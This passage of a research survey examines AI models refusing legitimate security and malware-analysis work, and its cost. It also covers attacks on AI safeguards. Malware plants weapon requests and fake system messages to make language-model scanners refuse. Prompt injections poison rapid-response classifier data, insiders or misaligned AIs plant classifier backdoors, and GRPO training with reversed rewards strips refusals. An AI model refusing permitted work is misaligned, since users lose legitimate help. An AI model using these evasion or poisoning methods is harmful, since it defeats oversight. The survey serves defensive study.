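Developers can also adjust how readily the model refuses. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) shifts the model's activations to reduce refusals caused by contaminated documents. This could also make the model refuse fewer harmful requests, so the paper's benchmark, RAGRefuse, combines contaminated documents with both harmless and harmful queries.

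Other defences limit how much one refusal can disrupt when planted text gets through. Frichette recommends that software detect a refusal, remove the text that triggered it and try again, with a human or a simpler program as backup. Each retry takes computing time and may give someone attempting a jailbreak another chance. The software also has to work out which document caused the refusal. Checking five documents separately takes five checks instead of one, and may miss harmful content spread across several of them.

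Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, spares users an outright refusal. This works only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer, and users still lose the capability they chose the stronger model for. Vetted access helps professionals whose work regularly triggers the classifiers, but they have to apply and the provider has to check them.

Monitoring is probably the best way to catch what a clean test set misses. An operator can watch for a sudden rise in refusals and record which documents were present at each refusal, so that a planted document stands out. This requires keeping records of what users asked. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all traffic on that model and others of similar capability to be retained for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)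 reports that the company introduced new privacy safeguards for business users in September.

For automated reviews, Olejnik advises treating a stopped run as "assessment incomplete" and repeating it another way. This prevents a refusal from passing as approval, but an attacker can still create a backlog. Agent systems must also either proceed or wait when a guardrail doesn't answer in time. Zhou and colleagues planted text that made guardrails reason for so long that response times rose by as much as 148 times, without any false positives. Such a delay stops the agent's work if the system fails closed, and lets the attacker bypass the guardrail if it fails open.

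## Malware that tries to make AI scanners refuse

A forced refusal can be especially useful to an attacker when the model is inspecting the attacker's own file. Security companies and software platforms increasingly use language models to examine suspicious code, and some malware authors now add text to their files for those models to read. In several cases from 2026, the text seems intended to make the model refuse and end the inspection before it reaches the malicious part.

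### How a refusal can hide a file

Malware analysis usually begins with triage, which quickly sorts files into those that look harmless and those that need more attention. When a language model does the triage, other software first extracts readable text from the file, such as a script's source code or the words left inside a compiled program. It then sends the text to the model with a question, such as whether the file is malicious. The model often answers in a fixed format so that the software can automatically block or allow the file.

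In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for Cisco's security research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) points out that the model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together. An attacker can exploit this without changing how the program runs by adding text in comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips but a language model reads. If a comment asks for help building a nuclear weapon, the model may refuse the whole task, or a safety classifier may stop the model, before it gives a verdict on the code.

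When the model refuses, the surrounding software has no verdict to act on. It can fail closed, holding the file back until something else has checked it, or fail open, treating the file as safe. Few developers would choose to fail open here, but they can easily do it by mistake, since software that blocks a file only when the verdict is "malicious" lets every refused file through.

Suppose a scanner checks 100 malicious files and catches 90% of those on which it gives a verdict. In 30 of the files, attackers have planted text that makes the model refuse. If the scanner fails open, letting those 30 through, it catches 63 of the other 70. Without the planted text, it would have caught 90 of the 100.

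Now suppose that the scanner sends every refused file to a person, who recognises all 30 malicious ones. The total caught rises to 93, three more than if nobody had planted anything. If the model also refuses 0.5% of the 9,900 harmless files, the person has about 50 more files to check, for a queue of about 80.

Write *m* for the number of malicious files, *d* for the scanner's detection rate, *r* for the share of malicious files that provoke a refusal, and *h* for the share of those that a later check catches:

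malicious files caught = *m* × [(1 − *r*) × *d* + *r* × *h*]

Failing open means *h* is zero. The planted text helps the attacker only if *h* is lower than *d*, so even a mediocre second check removes much of the benefit. A refusal is also a useful sign that a file may be malicious. In this example, 1% of all files are malicious, compared with 38% of the refused ones.

### From false assurances to forbidden requests

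The earliest cases tried to make malware pass as harmless instead of triggering refusals. Fetterman traces the practice to FRUITSHELL, a script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author told AI systems in a comment that the script was harmless and needed no analysis. Later that year, the security company Check Point found a Windows sample containing an instruction for the model to report no malware. According to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*, an AI analysis system still detected the malicious code when the researchers tested it.

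Text about forbidden subjects appeared in June 2026 in malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository where Python programmers download code. SC Media reports that the security company Socket first found 37 malicious files across 19 packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* then added 23 more. The attackers had tampered with real bioinformatics packages and published lookalikes of popular ones to steal developers' passwords and access tokens.

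The file that does the stealing opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and requests about biological and nuclear weapons, followed by the malicious code. Socket concluded from the comment's content and position that the attackers wanted to disrupt AI analysis. It expected this to work only against weak pipelines, such as those that feed the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted, and said the comment was no "magical bypass" of ordinary detection. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, brought the case to a wider audience and repeated that caveat.

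The same campaign also used the older approach, with text in the malware that instructs a model to classify the package as safe (The Hacker News, 2026). The two approaches conflict, because a model that refuses won't classify the package as safe either. The attackers may not have known which would work, if either.

Also in June, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a backdoor for Macs, which it attributes with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages. Most report technical trouble, such as expired credentials, a full disk or operations that keep failing, and others warn of security problems in the analysis. Their formatting imitates the markers that triage software places around a file, so a model could mistake them for messages from its own system. SentinelLABS believes the aim was to make the model abandon the analysis,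 cut it short or refuse.

Gaslight depends less on safeguards than the PyPI comment does, because a model with no safety training might also give up after reading that its session was failing. Safeguards therefore account for only part of the danger. SentinelLABS also mentions that leaked code from Shai-Hulud, the malware family that includes the PyPI campaign, contained Anthropic's test string for refusals.

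### GuardBreaker

The simplest version came from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that attacks targets in Ukraine. In late August, the security company ESET reported finding a script by the group with a comment containing a request for help with a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that fetches more malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that the group usually targets transport and energy, and has passed victims on to Sandworm, a unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

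In *GuardBreaker* (2026), published in September, ESET infers the purpose from the comment, which does nothing when the script runs. The inference is convincing because a request for a weapon has no other obvious place in a downloader, and because in other recent attacks the group checked whether victims were running well-known analysis tools. ESET also takes the comment as a sign that the group expected its target's defences to use AI. That may be right, but the group could also have added one line just in case.

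Fetterman's October survey covered 84 samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, from four families of malware with text aimed at AI analysis. The FRUITSHELL comment also turned up word for word in nine scripts that were not versions of FRUITSHELL, by at least four different attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos had already traced one piece of evasion text to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks, and had found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by real attackers. This copying shows that attackers find the trick easy to reuse, but they would probably copy it whether or not it worked, since adding a comment takes almost no effort.

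### Has it defeated a scanner?

The reports from Socket, SentinelLABS and ESET establish that attackers planted the text and make a good case for why, but none shows that the text got malware past a security product. SentinelLABS examined Gaslight without running it and did not test the fake messages on a triage system. It noted that no static engine on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, had yet detected the sample. But static engines look for known patterns in a file, so messages addressed to a language model are unlikely to be why they missed it.

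Socket's AI scanner flagged one of the PyPI packages, but that package is a poor test of the trick because it lacked the file with the planted comment. The attackers had either left the file out by mistake or planned to deliver it separately.

Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that a user on X did get a refusal when he gave the PyPI file to Anthropic's Fable, which responded with a notice that the chat was paused. The article calls this test unscientific and says scanning products are probably better configured. It also suggests that a developer who asks a chatbot about such a package might be told that it is fine. The paused chat doesn't support that, since the user could see that he had no verdict. The same refusal would be more dangerous in an automated pipeline, where it might go unnoticed.

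There is better evidence that refusals obstruct real defensive work. Cisco Talos (2026) reports that during a July breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's main cloud language model refused to analyse forensic data. Talos presents this as a case of built-in guardrails blocking legitimate security work. The models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* also refused about a third of requests for malware analysis. An operator whose scanner lets files through when the model refuses to analyse them may therefore already be missing malware, even if no attacker has planted a comment to cause a refusal.

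Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, which is the closest thing to a success rate. This is near the 30% in the worked example, but it may not measure refusals alone, because results that favour the attacker could include false clean verdicts. The figure also covers only the best techniques, and because it comes from tests, it doesn't show how often attackers succeed against products in use.

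### Cloudflare's experiment with false assurances

Cloudflare measured a related trick in much more detail. Its customers can run small programs, called Workers, on its network, and the company uses language models to look for abusive ones. In March 2026, its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of notices in several languages telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), published in April, tests how well such notices work. The notices contain no forbidden requests, so the experiment tests whether a model believes a false assurance rather than whether it refuses.

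The team inserted notices at random points in 100 scripts that it knew were malicious or abusive. It then asked seven models for verdicts, making 18,400 calls in total. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but describes three as frontier models and four as faster and cheaper.

The notices clearly lowered detection by one of the cheaper models, from 90% of the original scripts to 67% with 20 added comments and 72% with 1,000. Detection by another cheap model rose from 65% to 75% with 20 comments and 91% with 1,000. The frontier models' detection rates hardly changed with 20 comments and rose with 1,000. Averaged over all seven models, detection was 68% with no added comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000.

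The detection rate also varied with the language of the comments. With 1,000 comments, one of the cheaper models detected 68% of scripts when the comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian.

Cloudflare considers the comments' share of the file more important. The detection rate averaged 67.3% for the original scripts and fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. It rose to 77.0% at shares of 1–10%, 97.9% at 25–50% and 98.9% above 50%. The company concludes that a few subtle comments can get past a model, but a large number expose the attacker.

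File size probably explains much of this pattern. Twenty comments are a tiny share of a large file and a much bigger share of a small one, and the models missed most malicious code in large files even when nobody had added comments:

| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected, no added comments | Detected, 1 comment | Detected, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
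| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of about 67%, whether the scripts have no added comments or 20. So the low figure of 53.3% seems mainly to reflect a group with many large files. The comments may still have had a small effect of their own, because detection fell by about five percentage points in files over 3 MB, though it rose by about five in files under 100 KB.

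The high figures at the other end have a different problem, because Cloudflare left out replies that were not in the required format when it calculated detection by share of comments. With 1,000 comments or more, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused. A pipeline that blocks a file only after a clear verdict would let the script through in those cases. Cloudflare recognises this as a significant remaining risk but doesn't report how often the models failed this way. These failures are the only part of the experiment that directly concerns refusals, and they suggest that an attacker can sometimes cause a refusal without mentioning weapons.

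File size affected detection far more than what was written in the comments. Many of the large scripts contained big software libraries with a few malicious lines hidden among them. The models often missed those lines even when the whole script fitted into the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once. An attacker who can hide code this way has little need to provoke a refusal. ESET mentions a cruder version in a package on npm, a repository for JavaScript code, where the package's author repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious part.

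Cloudflare notes several limits of its study. Attackers may write subtler comments than the ones its team inserted by script, and the team had to shorten 47 of the 100 files. Providers that process text before or after it reaches the model could also get different results.

### Making a missing answer count

According to ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology publication, ESET's most important advice is never to let a single language model decide whether code is safe. ESET also urges businesses to find out what their AI tool inspects and what happens when it refuses, and to run further checks when output is missing. ESET sells security products with several layers of detection, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. However, the worked example supports the point about missing output, since a second check recovered all 30 hidden files.

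The second check can be automated. Socket lists several methods that planted comments don't affect, including pattern matching, analysis of the code's structure and rules based on what a program does. Another option is to run the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no harm, although Tom's Hardware reports that the PyPI malware can wipe itself when it detects a sandbox.

Cloudflare suggests removing comments before the model sees the code. This is easy and would defeat GuardBreaker as ESET describes it. It would not work on Gaslight, whose fake messages are stored as data inside a compiled program. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that attackers could also put text in variable names, which the model reads even though they don't affect how the program runs. Cloudflare suggests replacing those names with neutral ones. But accurate comments and names help the model understand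 what a program is for, so the more of them a defender removes, the harder the code is to interpret.

Before removing the planted text, defenders can use it to detect malware. Fetterman argues that the text has to be in plain language for a model to read it, and is therefore always detectable. A simple search could flag a nuclear weapons request in a downloader without a language model. A reworded request might get past a fixed list of phrases, and a broader search would raise false alarms in fields where dangerous subjects are normal. The PyPI attackers chose bioinformatics packages, some of which could mention pathogens for legitimate reasons.

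Operators could also use a model that refuses less, either by applying for vetted access to one with fewer restrictions or by running an open-weight model without refusal training. If a scanner outputs only a verdict, refusing to discuss weapons protects nobody, because the attacker could not receive instructions for making them. Either model would remove the weakness that GuardBreaker targets, but fake system failures and oversized files could still disrupt the analysis.

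Attackers can also exploit a scanner that fails closed. ESET warns that they could steer AI agents towards steps that require human review and take advantage of the delay. In the worked example, if someone uploaded 1,000 harmless files with the same planted text and the scanner refused each one, the review queue would grow from about 80 files to 1,080. At five minutes per file, the reviewer's work would increase from under seven hours to 90. An operator can limit the backlog by running cheaper automatic checks on refused files first and by capping how many files each account can submit. Files still waiting for review should stay blocked, or an attacker could fill the queue and then get real malware through.

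## Poisoning the data that safety classifiers learn from

Poisoning a classifier's training data adds new errors that the attacker chooses, whereas the attacks on chatbots and malware scanners described so far exploit errors that a safeguard already makes. Rapid response gives outsiders a way to poison that data.

### How rapid response works

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, doubted that providers could build a defence that resists every jailbreak, since attackers had publicly broken many such defences within hours of release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears, in four steps:

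1. The provider notices a jailbreak that got past the classifier, for example by checking answers after sending them or by paying people to report weaknesses.
2. A language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes many variants in the same style that ask for other harmful things.
3. The provider retrains the classifier on the observed jailbreak and its variants, which it labels unsafe, and on ordinary harmless messages.
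4. The provider resets the threshold to keep refusals at about their earlier level.

The variants matter because a single example doesn't show which of its features make it an attack. Suppose a jailbreak hides a dangerous request inside a story. Once the model has written a thousand versions with other requests, the main thing they share is the story framing, so the classifier learns to react to it.

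Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of jailbreak. A classifier retrained after one observed example of each cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%. Refusals of ordinary chats rose only slightly. Much of the benefit came from the variants the model wrote. Without them, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the model had tried to write 1,000 variants of each kind.

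The paper also warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks around it.

### How an outsider's influence grows

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this to a copy of the pipeline in *Rapid Poison*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They point out that Anthropic uses rapid response in its deployed safeguards.

The attacker in this threat model is an ordinary user who can send the provider jailbreaks in any wording, provided that each is still harmful and still pursues its original aim, which a judge model checks. He can't alter the harmless half of the training data or any label. A jailbreak enters the pipeline only after the provider notices it, so he also needs to be caught.

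The attacker targets the model that writes variants of the jailbreak. Because this model has to read the jailbreak, the attacker can include a prompt injection in it. If the injection works, the model returns harmless text that the attacker chose. The pipeline labels everything derived from a jailbreak as unsafe, including this text, so the attacker adds mislabelled examples to the training set without changing any labels.

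The experiment started with 900 observed jailbreaks, called references, 300 from each of three attack methods. The model wrote 1,000 variants per method, and the team added 3,000 harmless messages from WildChat to make a training set of 6,000. Each reference therefore led to an average of 3.33 training examples. To control 1% of the training set, or 60 examples, an attacker needs 18 poisoned references, which is 2% of the 900.

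Write *r* for the number of poisoned references, *R* for all references, *V* for the number of variants, *N* for the size of the training set and *s* for the share of injections that work:

poisoned share of the training set = (*r* × *s* × *V* / *R*) / *N*

With *s* at 100%, the 18 references give exactly 1%. Some injections fail, so the true share was lower.

The ratio *V*/*R* determines how much influence the attacker gains from each jailbreak. Huang and colleagues write that one crafted input expands into hundreds of poisoned examples, but in their own experiments each reference led to only three or four. Hundreds would be possible when the provider has seen very few examples of a new attack. Peng and colleagues designed their method for that situation, and in their tests a single observed jailbreak led to as many as 1,000 variants. An attacker who invents a new jailbreak may have written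 every example of it that the provider has.

### False positives on chosen subjects

A safety classifier learns to use whatever features separate examples labeled "safe" from those labeled "unsafe", including irrelevant ones. If every question about law in its training data is labeled "unsafe", it can learn that questions about law are unsafe. Researchers call this shortcut learning. An attacker who poisons the training data can use it to choose which harmless requests the classifier will block.

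Huang and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's open-weight classifier. They used Google's Gemini models to write the variants because GPT and Claude models refused. They trained the classifier until it was at least 90% accurate on validation examples from each attack method, so a provider who looked only at that figure would have thought the update had worked.

With 1% of the training set poisoned, the false positive rates were as follows:

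| Target | Harmless queries flagged on the target | Harmless queries flagged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text exam questions | 91% | 2% or less in other formats |
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 22% in plain text, up to 23% in other formats |
| Questions in JSON, a data format | 100% | Up to 8% in other formats |
| Questions in HTML or YAML, two further formats | 100% | Under 1% in other formats |
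| One exam subject (average of five tests) | 78% | 5% on other subjects |
| Queries that mention ChatGPT | 95% | Under 12% for queries that mention Claude or Gemini |

Without poisoning, the classifier flagged almost none of the exam questions. The format attacks worked nearly as well on a second set of questions that the attacker had not used, so the classifier had learned to react to the format rather than to particular questions.

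Results varied more by subject. When each subject was the target, the classifier flagged 98% of questions on professional law, 96% on econometrics, 75% on international law, 73% on machine learning and 47% on high-school biology. Attacks on econometrics also led the classifier to flag questions in other quantitative subjects. When professional law was the target, the classifier also flagged between 8% and 28% of questions on international law.

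The company-name attack was less precise under other training settings. In one variation, the classifier flagged 98% of queries about Gemini but also 47% of those about Claude and 56% of those about ChatGPT. The defender chooses these settings, so an attacker can't be sure that the classifier will flag only the targeted queries.

Attacks that targeted everyday queries in general needed more poisoned data. With 5% of the set poisoned, or about 90 references, the classifier flagged 39% to 50% of harmless messages across four collections, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% after a clean update. The paper's introduction gives a rate of up to 88% on broad harmless traffic with only 1% of the set poisoned, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

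A company could use such an attack to make a chatbot refuse questions about a competitor. An attacker could also weaken the entire classifier by raising its false positive rate until the provider had to relax the threshold, which would let more attacks through. The planted documents discussed earlier affect only queries that retrieve them, whereas a poisoned classifier blocks everyone who asks about the target until the provider retrains it.

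The attack can also produce false negatives. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the classifier missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a feature the attacker chose. A classifier can learn to treat a feature as a sign of safety if none of the unsafe training examples contain it.

Before publishing, Huang and colleagues told the developers they thought might be affected. They did not attack a deployed classifier. A real provider may collect more references, mix in more harmless data or check the variants before training on them.

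### Defences against poisoned references

Most of the effect depends on the prompt injection. When the team poisoned references by writing the company's name into them without a prompt injection, the classifier flagged only 6% to 9.5% of harmless queries that mentioned the name.

The paper's best result therefore came from replacing the model that writes the variants with Meta SecAlign, which is trained to ignore injected instructions. False positives on professional law fell from 98% to zero. This was a single test on one subject, against injections the team wrote by hand. Huang and colleagues expect injections adapted to the defence to work better, and cite several papers describing successful attacks on SecAlign and similar defences. They also suspect that a model specialised in paraphrasing would resist injections better than a frontier model but write worse variants.

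The other defence was a language model that screened each reference before the variant-writing step. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned references and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. On the hardest kind of injection, it missed 24%. At the 10.3% miss rate, about two of 18 poisoned references would get through, enough for six or seven training examples. To get 18 through, an attacker would have to submit about 175, which would be hard to hide among 300 references for one attack method.

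Screening worked less well for cleaning references. Among the poisoned references that the screen caught, removing the injection left nothing in 35% of cases and left traces of the injection in 56%. Discarding everything the screen flags would be simpler, but it would lose about 11 clean references in 300 and let an attacker keep a working jailbreak out of the training data by making it look poisoned. A person should therefore review the flagged references and rewrite any that contain a new attack.

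### An insider who edits the training data

An employee with access to the training data can mislabel examples directly, without having to trick a model into doing it. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, a project by the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic. Their attacker, who could also be a misaligned AI system, adds a few harmful requests that contain a trigger and labels them harmless. The attacker aims to create a backdoor that makes the trained classifier let through any harmful request containing the trigger.

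The team trained Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, to classify biological harm, using datasets of roughly 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. They inserted up to 32 poisoned examples and repeated each training run three times. At all three dataset sizes, 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work almost every time.

They then ran a similar experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the training data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 harmful requests, and with 128 it worked on all 100. A developer's routine tests before release could miss the backdoor.

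The internal results come from a single training run for each number of examples, so another run with 32 examples might give a figure well above or below 67. The team also measured robustness on fixed sets of attacks. Human testers, who adapt their attempts as they go, might have noticed a weakness that these sets missed. The team did not try automated methods of searching a finished classifier for backdoors.

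Bowers and colleagues advise companies to restrict internal access to the fine-tuning data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also recommend tamper-proof logs, programmes to detect insider threats, and records of where training data came from. Logs matter because some people will always need access to do their jobs. An insider could also sabotage the software around the classifier, but Bowers and colleagues think poisoned data may be easier to hide, because labels are subtle and companies may have no standard process for reviewing them.

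The insider and the outsider face different obstacles:

| | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sends jailbreaks to the provider's service | Edits the classifier's training data |
| Control over labels | Only indirectly, through the model that writes variants | Direct |
| Poison used in the tests | 18 references, which become about 60 examples | 32 to 128 examples |
| Share of the training set | Up to 1% of 6,000 | 0.1% to 0.4% for 32 examples |
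| What can go wrong | The provider never collects the jailbreak, or the injection fails | A colleague or an access log exposes the change |
| Most direct defence | A variant-writing model that resists injections | Fewer people with access, and a record of every change |

Anyone with an account can attempt the outsider's attack and retry if it fails. Far fewer people could carry out the insider's attack, but each would have a much better chance of success. Defences against one do little against the other, because a company that restricts access to its training data still has to add observed jailbreaks to it, and making a model resist prompt injections doesn't prevent an employee from changing a label.

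### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Thirty-two examples worked equally well in the smallest training set in the Anthropic study, where they were 0.4% of the data, and in the largest, where they were 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same pattern on a much larger scale. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

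The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, probably because clean examples don't contain the trigger and so do little to correct what the model has learned about it. However, extended further training on clean data alone slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

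If an attacker needed a fixed percentage, a developer could make poisoning harder simply by collecting more clean data. With a fixed number, more clean data costs the attacker nothing and helps hide the poison. Suppose a reviewer reads *n* randomly chosen examples from a training set of *N*, of which *k* are poisoned, and recognises any poisoned example on sight:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

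For a reviewer who reads 500 examples, the two cases compare as follows:

| Size of training set | Chance if 32 poisoned examples are enough | Chance if the attacker needs 0.4% of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 87% | 87% (32 poisoned examples) |
| 16,500 | 63% | 87% (66) |
| 33,000 | 39% | 87% (132) |

In a training set of a million examples, the chance of finding one of the 32 would drop below 2%.

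The required number isn't the same for every system, since the internal Anthropic classifier needed more than 32 examples for a fully reliable backdoor. Nor does the pattern apply to every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affects a language model's general quality. They found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the poisoned share:

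relative increase in perplexity ≈ *C* × (poisoned share)^*a*

Both *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. More clean data therefore protects a model from general damage. The rapid response results also suggest that broad damage takes more poison, since poisoning 1% of the set blocked a format almost completely, while 5% blocked at most half of everyday queries. Huang and colleagues used a training set of 6,000 in all their main experiments, so it is unclear whether 18 references would be enough in a larger one.

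Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small classifier for handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier misread 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised that figure to 60.5%.

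In the poisoned images, the patch always appears on a digit from 0 to 4, so the classifier can attribute the label 7 to the patch or to the shape of the digit. The clean images rule out the shape. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model in which *L* is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, the strength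 is 6%, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

An experiment with a language model gave similar figures. The hidden behaviour appeared in none of the replies after training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, but in 72% after the team added 100,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues used small language models and did not test safety classifiers, but their results show that developers can't prove a batch of data is harmless by training a model on that batch alone.

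### What data review can catch

Careful review might expose such poisoning. A harmful request labeled "harmless" is an obvious mistake, and a language model could check every label in a training set of 33,000 examples. Bowers and colleagues mention exhaustive automated review as a possible safeguard but did not test it.

Suppose the checking model disagrees with the label on 90% of the 32 poisoned examples and on 2% of the clean ones. It would flag 29 poisoned examples and about 660 clean ones. At one minute each, a person could review them all in under 12 hours. Three poisoned examples would remain, far fewer than the 32 that reliably worked in the study. To have 32 left after the check, the insider would have to plant about 320, and the reviewer would then see almost 290 suspicious labels.

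The objection is therefore strong when an insider mislabels examples but can't edit the data after the review or tamper with the checking model. It also shows that restricting access isn't the only practical defence.

Review is harder in rapid response because real jailbreaks often look harmless. The judge model in *Rapid Poison* rated 90% of the clean references and 97% of the poisoned ones as harmful, so checking the references this way would not have filtered out the poisoned ones. Checking the variants makes more sense, since an ordinary legal question labeled "unsafe" should stand out. But a filter that discards every harmless-looking variant would also discard well-disguised attacks, which the classifier most needs to learn. The provider also has to review quickly, because the jailbreak keeps working until the update is ready.

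Statistical filters look for poisoned examples by comparing the data with itself or with a trusted sample. *SAGE* (2026) reports that some of these filters tend to discard large amounts of clean data. Filters that rely on a trusted sample can fail when less than 1% of that sample is poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one detector perform worse than chance. An insider who can edit the training data may be able to edit the trusted sample too.

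Some poisoned examples contain no visible mistake. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested filters both when the defender knows only that poisoning is possible and when the defender knows the exact method and target. It concludes that poisoned data can survive defences that work on the data alone. Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing significantly underdeveloped.

Providers can also test the retrained classifier before deploying it, but the overall false positive rate may reveal little. If legal questions make up 0.5% of harmless traffic and the classifier starts blocking 98% of them, the overall rate rises only from a normal 0.5% to about 1%. A breakdown by subject would show the problem. Spill-over into other subjects also helps the defender, because if the classifier flagged another 5% of all other harmless traffic, the overall rate would rise above 5%.

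A provider can't list every subject or company name in advance, but it can run the old and new classifiers side by side on real traffic and examine the requests on which they disagree. Anthropic tested its probe in a similar way, in a shadow deployment. If someone had poisoned the update to block a competitor's name, that name would appear repeatedly among the disagreements. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor, because ordinary traffic doesn't contain the trigger.

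## Rewards, judges and fine-tuning as targets

A provider can retrain or replace a poisoned classifier, which is a separate program, but the main model's refusals are in its weights. Many of those refusals come from reinforcement learning, in which scores determine what the model learns. Anyone who controls those scores, or finds errors in them, can change what the model refuses.

### How scores become behaviour

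Human raters often compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate any new answer. A judge model can instead score each answer directly.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a training method that compares the scores of several answers to the same request. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) sets out the rule:

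advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The method also limits the size of each update and penalizes large departures from the starting model.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a harmful request. Answers A and D refuse, while B and C comply. A judge that rewards refusal gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, which have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A judge that rewards compliance gives the reverse:

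| Answer | Score if refusal earns the reward | Advantage | Score if compliance earns the reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (refuses) | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| B (complies) | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| C (complies) | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| D (refuses) | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Both cases use the same request, answers and arithmetic but different scores, which determine whether the model learns to refuse or to comply.

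The rule also determines which of a judge's errors matter. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, so a judge that inflates all scores equally does no harm. A mistake about a single answer is more serious, and training reinforces a mistaken approval more strongly when such approvals are rarer within the group. If all four answers are bad and the judge wrongly approves one, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If it wrongly approves one of 16 bad answers, the approved answer gets an advantage of 3.87.

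### Reversing the reward

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested the reversal on real models. They trained 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, using GRPO with a judge that rewarded compliance. In the most extreme version, the training data was a single, fairly mild harmful prompt with no example answer.

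After training on a single prompt, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 93% of the harmful requests in Sorry-Bench, a safety benchmark, up from 13%. Compliance reached at least 60% in every category of harm, although the training prompt concerned only one. Across the 15 models, compliance ranged from 11% to 78% before the training and from 76% to 98% after it.

The paper says the models largely kept their usefulness. That is true of general knowledge, where no model lost more than three points on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The ability to follow instructions suffered more. By the paper's own figures, scores on IFEval, a benchmark for this ability, fell by ten points or more on seven of the 15 models. Five of the models show how much the results varied:

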